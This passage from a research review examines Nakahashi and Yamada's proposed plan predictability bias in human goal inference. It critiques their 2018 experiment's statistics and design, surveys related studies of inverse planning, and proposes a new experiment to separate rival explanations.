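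The error is easier to see if the actions fit all four of D's plans as well as they fit C's. The actions then favor neither goal, so the correct probability of C is 0.50. With double counting, D's score is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, so C still gets 0.80. Double counting can also produce large errors when the plans are unequal. On the small grid where a robot wants either the trio or the pair of targets, the probability of the trio should be 0.10 after the robot goes left first, but double counting would reduce it to less than 0.01.

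The size of the distortion depends on how the observer judges predictability. Sreedharan and colleagues' score falls as the number of possible completions rises. If the actions have ruled out three of D's plans, C and D have one completion each, so weighting the correct posterior by this score would leave it at 0.80. If all four of D's plans are still possible, the weighting would favour C as strongly as double counting does.

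Neither calculation uses the length of the plans, so double counting biases inference towards plans with few competitors, whereas remaining cost biases it towards plans with few steps left.

### When a preference for sharp predictions is correct

Bayes' rule favours C over D because a hypothesis that allows many outcomes has to spread its probability over them. Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols (2018), in *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People*, illustrate this with a coin that comes up heads in 4 of 10 tosses. The probability of this result is 0.21 if the coin is fair. A rival hypothesis is that the chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 or any other tenth up to 0.8. If the chance were 0.4, the result would have a probability of 0.25, which is higher than for a fair coin. But the result's average probability over all eight values is only 0.11, so the evidence favours the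 fair coin.

D's four plans are like those eight values. An observer who judged D only by its best-fitting plan would consider C and D equally probable, which would be the opposite mistake from double counting. The preference for C results from averaging over plans and needs no separate rule that simple explanations are better. That matters because philosophers still disagree about when simplicity is a reason to believe something (Sober, 2026, *Ockham's Razor*).

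People seem to make this kind of adjustment. In Blanchard and colleagues' first experiment, 178 participants judged whether a family of three frog-like animals were "velmos" or "zorgits". Each animal had two red spots, and the young of both species inherit their number of spots from their mother. A quarter of velmos have two spots. Some participants read that zorgits always have two, others that they have between one and four, and others that they have between one and a hundred. On a scale from 1 (strongly favouring velmos) to 6 (strongly favouring zorgits), the average answer fell from 4.62 to 3.95 to 2.55 as the range for zorgits grew.

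In a second experiment, participants penalised the flexible hypothesis for its flexibility even though it could fit the evidence perfectly with the right parameter values. Only 6% of participants in the first experiment and 11% in the second mentioned flexibility when they explained their answers.

It is harder to say whether people penalise flexibility too much. In *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 202 participants saw ten dots scattered around a hidden point and judged which of two shapes contained the point. On a scale where 0 means no penalty for more flexible shapes and 1 means the penalty that Bayes' rule requires, participants' average penalty was 4.66 for a shape's number of dimensions and 2.21 for a feature related to its curvature. It was 1.12 when the best-fitting point lay on the shape's edge and 0.23 for the shape's volume,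 which measures how many distinguishable possibilities the shape contains.

On the same scale, an observer who double counts in the example with C and D would score 2, because the observer would apply the penalty for D's four plans twice. A goal's number of plans probably corresponds most closely to volume, which participants penalized much too little. This is weak evidence against double counting, because judging shapes may have little in common with judging goals. But it shows that people can prefer sharper hypotheses without preferring them too much, so a study of the plan predictability bias has to compare people's preference with the correct one.

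### The door the agent has walked past

Remaining cost has problems even in a very simple scene. An agent starts at position 0 on a straight path, with door A at 4 and door B at 10. It walks past A and reaches 6. The table gives the probability of A at several positions, again with β = 0.5.

| Agent's position | Probability of A from total and best cost | Probability of A from remaining cost alone |
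|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

At 6 the agent is 2 steps from A and 4 steps from B, so an observer who considers only the remaining cost believes that the agent wants A. The observer is almost certain of A before the agent has moved, and still prefers it until the agent is 3 steps beyond the door. This is absurd, because an agent who wanted A would have stopped there. These numbers are the formula's predictions, not measured answers, but people seem very unlikely to give them, especially as Baker and colleagues found that people infer goals approximately rationally in simple scenes, so the bias cannot hold everywhere in this pure form.

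The published model can avoid the mistake if a plan is defined as a complete route. In Nakahashi and Yamada's experiment, a plan is a combination of parts to collect. If a plan in the new scene is likewise a door to reach, each goal has one plan and the remaining cost determines the answer. But if a plan is a complete route, A has at least two plans: the agent could walk 4 steps and stop, or go on to 6 and come back, which takes 8. If these are A's only plans, an agent who wants A would take the longer one with a probability of 0.12. The factor P(plan | goal) then lowers A's probability, and the model gives B a probability of 0.76. The full model gives B 0.89 with the same plans, so some bias remains, but it no longer changes the answer.

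The same refinement weakens the earlier example, in which the agent had wasted one step if its goal was A. If A has one plan of 7 steps and one of 8, and B has a single plan of 10, the model's probability for A falls from 0.73 to 0.51. The strength of the predicted bias therefore depends heavily on which plans the observer is assumed to consider, including plans the agent has already passed up.

Nakahashi and Yamada propose the bias for complex situations, so they might answer that a path with two doors is too simple for it to appear. But their formula doesn't remove the bias in simple scenes, since β₃ has the same value whether a goal has one plan or fifty. They suggest that some factors may determine how strong the bias is, but don't name them. β₃ might grow with the number of plans. Or observers might consider the agent's alternatives when these are obvious, as when someone walks past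 a door, and neglect them when finding them takes a search.

Researchers could test both possibilities by adding routes to a map without changing the lengths of existing ones. If every route to either goal, including those that begin with the observed moves, gained a duplicate of the same length, the correct probabilities would stay the same. If people's answers then shifted towards the goal with less left to do, that would suggest that the bias grows with complexity.

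## The 2018 experiment and how much it shows

Nakahashi and Yamada tested the plan predictability oriented model against the full inverse planning model in a single experiment, which they call "item creating".

### The item-creating task

An agent moves around a grid with coloured parts on it. The parts are squares, triangles, small rectangles and circles, and each type comes in two or three colours. The agent's goal is to make a particular product, such as a green square with a blue triangle. A product contains two, three or four parts, each of a different type. The agent always collects a square first, then a triangle, then a small rectangle, then a circle, and stops when the product is complete.

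The grid holds several copies of the same part, and Nakahashi and Yamada treat each choice of copies as a plan. With two copies of each part, a product of four parts would have 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 plans. It would have 24 times as many if the agent could collect the parts in any order, so the fixed order removes much of the complexity that is supposed to cause the bias.

Nakahashi and Yamada recruited adults in Japan through Yahoo's crowdsourcing service. Participants learned the rules and took a short test, and those who failed it got the instructions again. In each of nine tasks, they saw a grid, the first part of the agent's path and four candidate products. They picked the product they thought most likely and rated the likelihood of all four on a seven-point scale. Nakahashi and Yamada discarded participants who rated every candidate the same or who did not give their highest rating to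 the product they had picked. They don't report how many people this removed. The remaining 47 participants (29 women, 13 men and 5 of unknown gender) had a mean age of 39.

In each task, the product contains k types of part, the agent has already collected n of them, and the k − n missing types come in c colours. The last column of the table gives the number of k-part products that the agent could still make with the parts it holds.

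| Missing parts | Tasks (k, n, c) | Products still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 2), (3, 2, 2), (4, 3, 2) | 2 |
| 1 | (2, 1, 3), (3, 2, 3), (4, 3, 3) | 3 |
| 2 | (3, 1, 2), (4, 2, 2) | 4 |
| 3 | (4, 1, 2) | 8 |

In task (4, 2, 2), the agent has collected a green square and a blue triangle and still needs a small rectangle and a circle, each available in two colours. An observer following the full model would ask, for each candidate product, whether an agent that wanted it would have begun with this particular square and triangle. If there were two copies of each part, the observer would have to compare 16 plans for every candidate. The plan predictability model also accounts for how far the agent still has to go, so it gives extra weight to a product whose rectangle and circle lie close to the end of the path. Nakahashi and Yamada present this task as an example of good agreement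 between people's ratings and their model, whereas the full model fitted the ratings poorly.

### Results

The plan predictability model fitted people's ratings better than the full model in all nine tasks.

| Measure | Full inverse planning model | Plan predictability oriented model |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the average ratings | 0.765 | 0.916 |
| Average correlation with one participant's ratings | 0.513 | 0.638 |
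| The same, with the strength of the bias fitted to each participant | – | 0.738 |
| Correlation between a model's fit and the number of missing parts | −0.714 | 0.116 |

The first row compares 36 average ratings, one for each candidate in each task, with the probabilities each model gives to the same candidates. A correlation of 1 would mean the ratings rise in a straight line with the probabilities. Squaring the correlations shows that the full model accounts for 59% of the variation in the average ratings and the plan predictability model for 84%. The correlations with individual participants' ratings are lower because averaging removes much of the noise.

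Nakahashi and Yamada compared the two sets of individual correlations with a t-test and found a significant difference (p = 0.03). The test accounts for variation among participants but not among maps. It suggests that another group of people would show a similar difference on the same nine maps, but we can't conclude from it that the difference would appear on nine new ones.

### Choosing the candidates and comparing the ratings

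Nakahashi and Yamada arranged each grid so that one product was the most likely goal under the full model, another was the most likely under the plan predictability model, and the other two were unlikely under both. Testing cases where the models disagree makes sense, because we can't use cases where they agree to choose between them. But we can't infer from these cases how often people would be misled in ordinary situations, where the same goal may usually be the most likely under both models.

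The two unlikely candidates raise both correlations, because people give them low ratings and almost any model gives them low probabilities. A hypothetical task shows how large this effect can be.

| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Product 4 | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | |
| Model with the same favourite as people | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
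| Model with a different favourite | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Model with the same favourite but too much confidence | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The model with a different favourite has a correlation of 0.82, but its correlation would be −1 without products 3 and 4. The full model's 0.765 is therefore less impressive than it looks. The unlikely candidates also make the gap between the models smaller, so they don't cast doubt on the finding that the plan predictability model did better.

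The overconfident model is a more serious problem. It ranks the same product first as people do, yet its correlation is hardly better than that of the model that ranks the wrong product first. This can happen because Nakahashi and Yamada compared raw ratings, which can be high for several products at once, with probabilities, which can't add up to more than 1. Correlation ignores differences of scale, and they treated both models the same way, but a model can still fit worse because its probabilities are too extreme or too even, which depends on its rationality parameters. Nakahashi and Yamada set these to 0.3 for the full model and don't report trying other values, so some of the full model's poor fit may come from that choice.

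Nakahashi and Yamada could have avoided this difficulty by counting the products that participants picked. If most people had picked the product that the plan predictability model ranked first over the one that the full model ranked first, this would have been direct evidence for the bias, whatever the parameters. They collected the picks but used them only to decide whom to exclude.

The value of β₃, the strength of the bias, is also somewhat uncertain. The 2018 paper and Nakahashi's dissertation give different values for it but report correlations that are identical to three decimal places, so one value is probably a misprint. With β₃ = 0.5, a plan with two fewer steps left gets 2.7 times as much weight, and with β₃ = 0.4 it gets 2.2 times as much. This difference would probably not reverse the result, but anyone recomputing it would have to guess β₃ as well as the intended formulas.

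### Tasks with more missing parts

The full model fitted worse when more parts were missing, with a correlation of −0.714 between its fit and the number of missing parts, k − n (p = 0.03). Its fit was especially low in tasks (3, 1, 2), (4, 1, 2) and (4, 2, 2), the only three with more than one missing part. This pattern supports Nakahashi and Yamada's prediction that people would depart from full inverse planning when the agent has many ways to continue. Their own model's fit showed no such decline, so they conclude that task complexity does not affect that model.

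Nine tasks is a small sample for either conclusion. Six of them have one missing part, two have two, and one has three. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for the full model's correlation is about −0.93 to −0.09. The interval for the plan predictability model is about −0.59 to 0.72, so its fit might also decline considerably with complexity. Each combination of k, n and c had only one grid, so any peculiarity of the three harder grids would look like an effect of complexity.

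The candidates may also explain part of the pattern. If all four candidates in each task had the same number of parts, some tasks must have included impossible candidates. In task (2, 1, 2), the agent has a square and needs a triangle in one of two colours, so only two products are still possible. The other two candidates must contain a square of the wrong colour, and both people and models could reject them at once. The same is true of tasks (3, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 2), and the three tasks with c = 3 must each include at least one impossible candidate. When two or three parts are missing, there are enough possible products to fill all four places. The full model may therefore have fitted better in the simpler tasks because they contained easier candidates, even if people reasoned in the same way throughout. Nakahashi and Yamada do not discuss this possibility.

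### Individual differences

Most participants' ratings correlated better with the plan predictability model, but some correlated better with the full model. Nakahashi and Yamada infer that people's rationality is limited to different degrees, and that participants whose ratings fitted the full model recognised the agent's intentions rationally. They also found which value of β₃, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, best fitted each participant's ratings. Many participants had a strong bias by this measure, but others had a weak one or none. Using a separate value for each participant raised the average correlation from 0.638 to 0.738.

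Some rise was inevitable, because choosing the best of eleven values for each person can't give a worse fit than using one of those values for everybody. A fairer test would estimate each person's β₃ from some of the tasks and use it to predict their ratings on the rest.

The spread of best values is also hard to interpret. Each value depends on 36 ratings, half of which were for candidates that were unlikely under both models. Random variation in the ratings would spread out the best values even if everyone had the same bias. If the differences are real, people who show a strong bias on one set of grids should also show it on another, but no one has tested this. If the bias arises because people can't keep track of many plans, those with a larger working memory might also show less of it.

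The average ratings are harder to interpret if the differences between people are real. If 70% of people gave the predictable product a 7 and its rival a 1, and the other 30% did the opposite, the averages would be 5.2 and 2.8. A model with a moderate bias toward the predictable product might fit those averages well, even though nobody had a moderate bias.

### Short paths, few plans or the nearest part

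The experiment's main weakness is that several other ways of thinking would lead people to the same answers. Nakahashi and Yamada did not vary the length of the remaining path and the number of competing plans separately, so we can't tell from their model's better fit which kind of predictability people prefer, if either. Their formula gives more weight to short remaining paths, but their explanation, that people can't evaluate many plans, fits a preference for few competing plans at least as well.

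Nakahashi and Yamada also didn't test a simple distance rule, such as "the agent will take the nearest part it can use". In six of the nine tasks only one part is missing, so all that remains of a plan is to reach that part, and the model's predictability factor favours whichever product has a copy of its missing part closest to the agent. The model also includes how good the whole plan is for its goal, so its predictions can sometimes differ from the simple rule's, but they don't report whether this happened on any of their grids. Someone who ignored plans and looked for the nearest useful part might have given much the same ratings.

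A prior that favours easy goals, like the one in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine*, could also produce similar answers without any mistake about the agent's actions. Nakahashi and Yamada did not test the full model with such a prior.

Comparing the new model only with the standard one was reasonable for a first test, but the 2018 result would have been much more informative with a set of alternatives like the one Nakahashi had used in an earlier study with Chris Baker and Joshua Tenenbaum. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) compared the main model with three others, including a rule that treated every item on a warehouse worker's path as something the worker wanted.

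### Later work

Searches by title, method and author found no replication of the experiment and no independent test of the model, though the searches did not cover every paper that cites the experiment. The dissertation reports the same 47 participants and results. Its rescue experiment measured how well people worked with different computer agents, but participants were not asked to name an agent's goal.

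Even Nakahashi and Yamada, who invented the model, did not use it in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy With Implicit Guidance Agent* (2021). In that study, a computer agent had to anticipate how a human partner would interpret its movements. They gave the agent ordinary inverse planning for this and cited the 2018 paper only as one of several variations on that approach.

Other researchers have studied limited rationality in goal inference without including the model. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) assumes that the observed agent makes mistakes and that the observer reasons about them in an approximately Bayesian way. It compares its main model with simplified versions of that model and with a Boltzmann-rational agent. The 2018 result has therefore been neither confirmed nor refuted.

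### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A new experiment could keep the item-creating task but use grids on which the observed path favours neither product. The agent would start in the middle, and the right half of the grid would be the left half rotated 180 degrees. Each half would have one square and one triangle, and the agent would collect the pair on the right. Every plan that begins on the right has an equally long counterpart that begins on the left, so an agent whose choices depend only on cost would go right half the time whichever product it wanted. If two products were equally likely at the start, an unbiased observer should therefore still consider them equally likely after seeing the path. This is true for any value of β, so the correct answer does not depend on how rational the observer thinks the agent is.

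The experimenter would again toss a coin in front of the participants, this time to choose between product A and product B, so that both are equally likely at the start. Both products need a small rectangle and a circle, but in different colours. The table shows what the agent still has to do on two kinds of grid once it has the square and the triangle.

| | Grid 1, product A | Grid 1, product B | Grid 2, product A | Grid 2, product B |
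|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to the next part | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Steps to finish | 5 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Equally short ways to finish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On grid 1, product A needs less work to finish, but product B has fewer competing plans. On grid 2, product A again needs less work, but the nearest useful part belongs to product B. The untested predictions below follow from the models' definitions, with β₃ = 0.5, if we ignore roundabout plans such as crossing to the other half of the grid.

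| Observer | Probability of A on grid 1 | Probability of A on grid 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prefers plans with few steps left | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Prefers plans with few competitors, by counting a plan's probability twice | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Expects the agent to take the nearest useful part | 0.50 | Below 0.50 |

Each kind of observer gives a different pair of answers, so the experimenter could tell them apart by counting how often people pick each product. The layout would also have to control for direction. *Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (2017) mentions studies in which people strongly preferred to interpret movement as continuing in a straight line. Reaching the next part should therefore require an equally sharp turn for each product.

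The experimenter would need many grids of each kind, with varied colours and positions, because an unnoticed feature of either grid in a single pair could sway people. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) similarly divided 16 scenarios into four conditions designed to separate rival accounts of goal inference. The experimenter should also choose the rival rules before collecting data. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) preregistered several measures of distance as alternatives to its own model.

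Nakahashi and Yamada might object that people would notice the two halves match, or that the task is too simple for the bias to appear. The experimenter could answer both objections by adding copies of parts to both halves until the map became hard to take in at a glance. The correct answer would remain 0.50 as long as the halves still matched.

A second group of participants could show whether predictability itself is responsible. They would be told which product the agent wants and then click on the parts they expect it to take, much as participants did in the study by Fisac and colleagues. On grid 2, each product has only one short way to finish, so people should predict both plans almost equally well. If the first group still favoured product A there, the result would support Nakahashi and Yamada's formula but not their explanation, because people would be preferring nearly complete goals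 whether or not their plans are easier to predict.

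## What other studies of goal inference show

Searches have found only one direct test of the plan predictability bias, Nakahashi and Yamada's experiment. But psychologists have often asked people to infer an agent's goal. Some of those studies, though designed to answer other questions, used scenes in which a biased observer would answer differently from an unbiased one.

### Which results could reveal the bias

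People may revise their guesses sensibly after every move and still ignore the routes that the agent could have taken, so evidence of sensible revision doesn't count against the bias. According to the earlier formulas, an observer who judges goals only by the number of steps left gives each goal a score that differs from the correct one by the factor exp(−β × best cost). This factor depends on the map and not on the agent's moves, so each new move changes the odds by the same ratio for this observer as for an unbiased one. If a move brings the agent one step closer to goal A and takes it one step further from goal B, both observers multiply the odds of A by exp(2β). This conclusion follows from published definitions but is not itself a published finding.

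Asking people before the agent moves is more informative, because an observer who counts the remaining steps will already favour the nearer goal. It also helps to show the same path on two maps, only one of which has a better route to a certain goal than the one the agent takes. An unbiased observer will think that goal less likely on the map with the better route, but an observer who counts remaining steps will not.

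### Better routes in a maze

The maze experiments of Baker and colleagues include such a pair of maps. Sixteen participants watched a small circle move through mazes 17 squares wide and 9 high. In each maze, goal A was in the upper right corner, B was in the lower right corner, and C's position varied. A wall rose from the bottom edge between the start and the right side. In each of 99 animations, the circle paused partway and participants rated how likely each goal was.

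When the wall was solid, the shortest way to either A or B went over the top of it, and participants rated the two goals about equally likely while the circle was on that path. In other mazes, the wall had a gap. If the circle went over the top instead of through the gap, participants thought B was much less likely. They rated A nearly twice as likely as B even when the circle's latest moves fitted both goals equally well, apparently because a circle heading for B would have used the gap.

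An observer who counted only the remaining steps would have no reason to lower the probability of B because of a gap. A gap can't make the rest of the journey to B any longer, and it hardly helps a circle that is already going over the top towards A. The comparison is therefore good evidence that people weigh the alternatives an agent passed up, at least in simple mazes.

It is weaker evidence against a preference for plans with few competitors. Going over the top is an unlikely plan for someone who wants B and could use the gap. An observer who counted that plan's probability twice would also lower the probability of B, but by too much.

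Baker and colleagues directly tested one shortcut, the rule that an agent's goal is whatever it last moved towards. They compared it with three versions of inverse planning in the first experiment and two others. In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the circle's goal had been at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and predicted how the same agent would travel from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's answers.

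| Assumption about the agent | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier moment | New path |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Its goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may visit another place on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its goal is what it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The shortcut did nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because the two gave the same answer in most of the mazes. Its large errors all came in mazes with a gap, when the circle's latest moves did not distinguish A from B. A high overall correlation may therefore hide a model's failure in the few cases where its answers differ from a better model's.

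The third experiment provides more evidence that people compare a path with the best one available. When the path bent around a wall, participants expected the agent to travel directly next time. If it bent with nothing in the way, they inferred that the agent had wanted to visit the place where it turned. They were more confident of this when the detour was larger or when the agent had passed through the same place on several journeys.

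These mazes may have been too simple for the bias to appear. They had only a few possible goals, and the circle left a visible trail, so participants did not have to remember its route.

The success of the model with changing goals also makes the bias harder to detect. If an agent may have changed its mind, a route it passed up long ago is weak evidence of what it wants now. People who seem to ignore the agent's earlier alternatives may then be reasoning correctly about an agent whose goals may change. Researchers testing for the bias should tell participants that the goal stays the same.

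### Expecting efficient movement

To notice that an agent has passed up a better route, an observer needs some idea of how an efficient agent would have moved. Perception experiments suggest that people form this idea quickly, even when nobody asks them to.

Hudson, McDonough and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual teleology*, showed 85 people videos of a hand reaching for an object. The hand vanished partway, and participants touched the screen where they had last seen the fingertip. When the hand reached straight towards an obstacle, they touched 5.7 pixels higher than when it made the same movement with nothing in the way. When the hand made a needless arc over empty space, they touched 8.7 pixels lower than when it made the same arc over an obstacle. In both cases, adding or removing the obstacle shifted their answers towards the path that would have been efficient.

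In *Expectations of efficient actions bias social perception*, McDonough and Bach (2023) repeated the experiment online with 133 participants and found shifts of 2.5 and 4.9 pixels in the same directions. In both studies, the shifts were larger when participants had to say in advance which way the hand should go.

More abstract goals have a similar effect. In *Observers translate information about other agents' higher-order goals into expectations* (McDonough, Parrotta and colleagues, 2025), a man said something like "I'm really hungry!" before reaching towards two objects, such as a donut and a screwdriver. Participants then reported where his hand had vanished. Their reports shifted towards the object that suited the statement, by 3.6 pixels if they had to work out which object he wanted and by 1.4 pixels if they only listened. The reports did not shift reliably when he said that he was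 not hungry. Each experiment had 54 participants.

In all three studies the observer already knows the goal and expects a certain movement, whereas goal attribution means inferring the goal from the movement. The results show that people have the expectations that inverse planning requires, but not that they use them to choose between goals. McDonough and Bach mention earlier work on hand grips in which people's perceptual shifts did not match the goals they named on the same trials.

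The shifts might even make a wrong guess harder to correct. An observer who expects the agent to want A may see a detour as smaller than they otherwise would, and so underestimate the evidence against A. The effect would be tiny, though, since 8.7 pixels is less than one per cent of the height of Hudson and colleagues' screen.

### Easy goals

In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) studied what people believe about goals before seeing any action. They used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, so boxes can't reach some positions. They recruited 100 people and analysed the answers of 95. Participants first tried to solve 23 puzzles, nine of which had no solution. They then saw maps with two marked positions and judged, on a six-point scale, where a player intended to push the box. The researchers converted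 these answers to probabilities between 0 and 1.

On 20 maps, the player had not yet moved. When only one of the two positions was reachable, 61% of answers favoured it, and people gave it an average probability of 0.59. This preference seems to be mostly about difficulty, because on maps with one easy goal, people leaned towards it just as much when the harder goal was possible as when it was impossible.

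Zhang and colleagues captured these answers with a simple prior. A goal's difficulty is 5 plus the fewest steps needed to reach it, and an impossible goal counts as 26 steps away, like the hardest possible one. The probability of goal A is then

P(A) = difficulty of B / (difficulty of A + difficulty of B)

Across the 20 maps, this formula correlated with the average answers at 0.91.

An observer who counts remaining steps would also favour easy goals before the agent moves, but much more strongly than people did. If two goals are 9 and 26 steps away, the formula of Zhang and colleagues gives the nearer one a probability of 31 / (14 + 31), or 0.69. Scoring by remaining cost with β₃ = 0.5, as in the 2018 paper, gives it more than 0.99. β₃ would have to be about 0.05 to give 0.69. The comparison is rough, because steps in different puzzles may not be equally costly and people may avoid the ends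 of a rating scale, but people's preference was mild.

A single move was also enough to reverse participants' initial lean toward the reachable goal. On one type of map, they gave that goal an average probability of 0.56 before any action. This rose to 0.81 if the player then made a move that suited it and fell to 0.24 if the move suited the unreachable goal. When participants had solved the same maps themselves, 88% had made the expected move. An observer who started at 0.56 and applied Bayes' rule with that figure would have moved to 0.90 or 0.15. Participants therefore updated in the right direction, but by slightly too little.

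We can't tell whether the initial preference for easy goals was a mistake, because the experimenters chose the goals and there was no underlying rate of easy and hard goals for participants to learn.

### One good route or two

Some of the Sokoban maps had one good route to the first goal and two to the second. Zhang and colleagues designed them to study how people interpret a pause, expecting observers to think that a player who hesitated was choosing between two routes. The maps also provide a test of whether people prefer to attribute goals that can be reached by few good plans.

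Suppose a player with two good routes takes each half the time. The table shows the probability that the player's goal is the one with a single good route, before any action and after a move that fits both goals. The figures in the first two rows were calculated for this report from the definitions given earlier.

| Observer | Before any action | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.50 | 0.67 |
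| Counts a plan's probability twice | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Participants | 0.50 | 0.56 to 0.58 |

Before the player moved, participants showed almost no preference for the goal with one good route. After the move, their judgments shifted towards it, as Bayes' rule requires, but by less than they should have. Someone who counted predictability twice would have shifted too far. The range in the last cell covers players who paused for a long time (0.56) and those who moved quickly (0.58), so the pause made little difference.

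This is probably the best available evidence on whether people prefer few competitors, and it suggests that they don't. But the averages include maps on which one goal was impossible, and real players may not have divided evenly between the two routes. People may also behave differently when a goal has dozens of routes instead of two, which they can easily keep in mind.

If the movement itself is the goal, only one plan can achieve it. Someone whose goal is to slide left, then slide right and then jump has to make those movements in that order. In *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) investigated when people attribute such goals. Their participants watched a cartoon character jump and slide from side to side, then described its intention in their own words. When the character was alone on the screen, 50 of 102 people said that it intended to make the movements,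 and 33 named an outside goal such as reaching something. When the same movements put coloured balls into matching boxes, all 26 participants said that it was sorting the balls.

People who named the movement as the goal also made more definite predictions about what came next. Schachner and Carey analysed predictions from 43 of them, and 36 expected Tim to continue the pattern. Of the 26 people who had seen the same video but named an outside goal, 15 expected him to continue it.

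People said that an agent's goal was the movement itself only when nothing else made sense of the behaviour. If they always preferred the goal that fixed the agent's movements most completely, they would have named the movement every time, because that goal fits any behaviour perfectly. In another experiment, Tim hopped towards a box while holding a star, and none of 30 participants said that hopping was his goal. When he hopped towards the box and then back again, 10 of 30 did. The movement also had to look deliberate. When a machine pushed a sleeping Tim along the same path as in the first experiment, none of 30 people called the movement his goal, compared with 14 of 30 when he moved by himself.

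Schachner and Carey explain this with the Bayesian preference for sharp predictions that Blanchard and colleagues studied. Countless movements are possible, so the probability that any particular one is itself the goal starts very low. An outside goal that makes the movement efficient will be a better explanation, but if there is no such goal, the best explanation left may be that the movement is the goal.

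The results therefore show that people don't attribute an implausible goal just because its plan is the most predictable. They are weaker evidence about whether people have a moderate bias toward predictable plans, because the outside goals in these scenes also had predictable plans. The colour of each ball determined which way Tim had to go, and the shortest way to the box was a straight line. A stricter test would use an outside goal that explained the movements but that Tim could have achieved in many equally good ways.

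### Agents who plan badly

People who answer orange in the two-door puzzle might not assume that the robot plans well. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues studied how observers interpret agents who make mistakes (*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, 2021).

In the first experiment, 18 participants watched an agent try to collect one of three gems in a maze with locked doors. Each key opened only one door. In one sequence, the agent used a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem before collecting the other keys, and so locked itself out. Participants recognised the red gem as the agent's goal as soon as it opened the first door, although it could no longer reach the gem. At that moment, a model that assumed Boltzmann rationality lowered the probability that the goal was the red gem and raised the probability of a yellow gem that the agent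 could still reach.

The second experiment had 27 participants, who watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one sequence, the agent spelled "paer". Participants concluded that it was trying to spell "pear", but the Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which was four single-block moves away, compared with six for "pear".

An observer who correctly counted the remaining steps would have gone wrong in both cases, because the red gem could not be reached in any number of steps and "reap" was closer than "pear". But standard inverse planning went wrong too, so these examples are not specific evidence against the plan predictability bias. They show that people can recognise a goal from a failed attempt, which neither rule allows for. In another model, the agent may plan only a few steps ahead, confuse one goal with another or make a slip. This model's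 answers correlated with people's at 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second. The first experiment's version left out confused goals because the gems were too simple to be confused.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar result in Sokoban when they compared 15 combinations of a prior and a model of the player. The best combination used their prior favoring easy goals and a model of a player who looks only a limited way ahead and keeps planning while moving. Combinations that assumed a perfect planner did much worse, and changing the model of the player mattered more than changing the prior.

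This may explain why, on the maps with one easy goal, participants became more confident in that goal after seeing the player's first moves. Their average probability for it rose from 0.69 to 0.86 if the player moved quickly and to 0.75 if the player paused, even though the moves were equally good for either goal and so would not have revealed a perfect planner's goal. One likely reason is that a player with a difficult goal often hesitates or starts badly. When participants solved these puzzles themselves, they took an average of 2.8 seconds over the crucial move for the easy goal and 7.8 seconds for the hard one.

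The rise can be explained without either kind of predictability. The moves brought both goals closer by the same amount, so counting the remaining steps would not have changed the odds. People seem to have considered how an ordinary, fallible player would behave with each goal, which is still inverse planning.

### Goals that come to mind

The experiments so far gave participants a short list of goals. In everyday life, an observer has to think of possible goals first, and this may introduce additional errors.

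Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied goal inference with a game called Block Words. An agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower, and observers guess which word the agent is spelling. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities. Each of 100 participants saw 8 of the 16 scenarios and could add or remove guesses whenever the agent paused.

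Suppose the agent has placed "i" on top of "n" and "k". Many people will guess "pink". If the agent then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" still fits the letters in the stack, but someone spelling it would be unlikely to cover the "p" they needed next. In scenarios like this, participants dropped guesses that no longer made sense given the agent's actions, and they were much more accurate than a model that only completed partial words.

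The participants did not behave like perfect Bayesian observers either. The model that matched them best generates a few words suggested by the latest tower, checks how well each one explains all the agent's actions, and discards the poor ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored each model by dividing the total probability that the model and people both gave to the same words by the total probability that either gave to any word. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

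| Comparison with participants' guesses | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Thinking of a few words and checking them | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| Checking every possible word | 0.31 |
| Completing partial words without checking | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Another group of participants | 0.44 |

The models differ only slightly, but there is also little room for improvement, since the overlap between two random halves of the participants was only 0.44. Measuring overlap also avoids the weakness of the correlations in the 2018 study, because a model's score doesn't rise when it and the participants both rule out a word. The version that tracked only two words at a time had the highest overlap and came closest to matching how much people's answers varied.

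In some scenarios, the agent's first few moves suggested a word that was not its goal. In one of them, participants kept favouring "atom" and "custom" after the agent's actions should have made them doubtful. They were slower to give up a misleading guess than the model was when it could consider many words at once.

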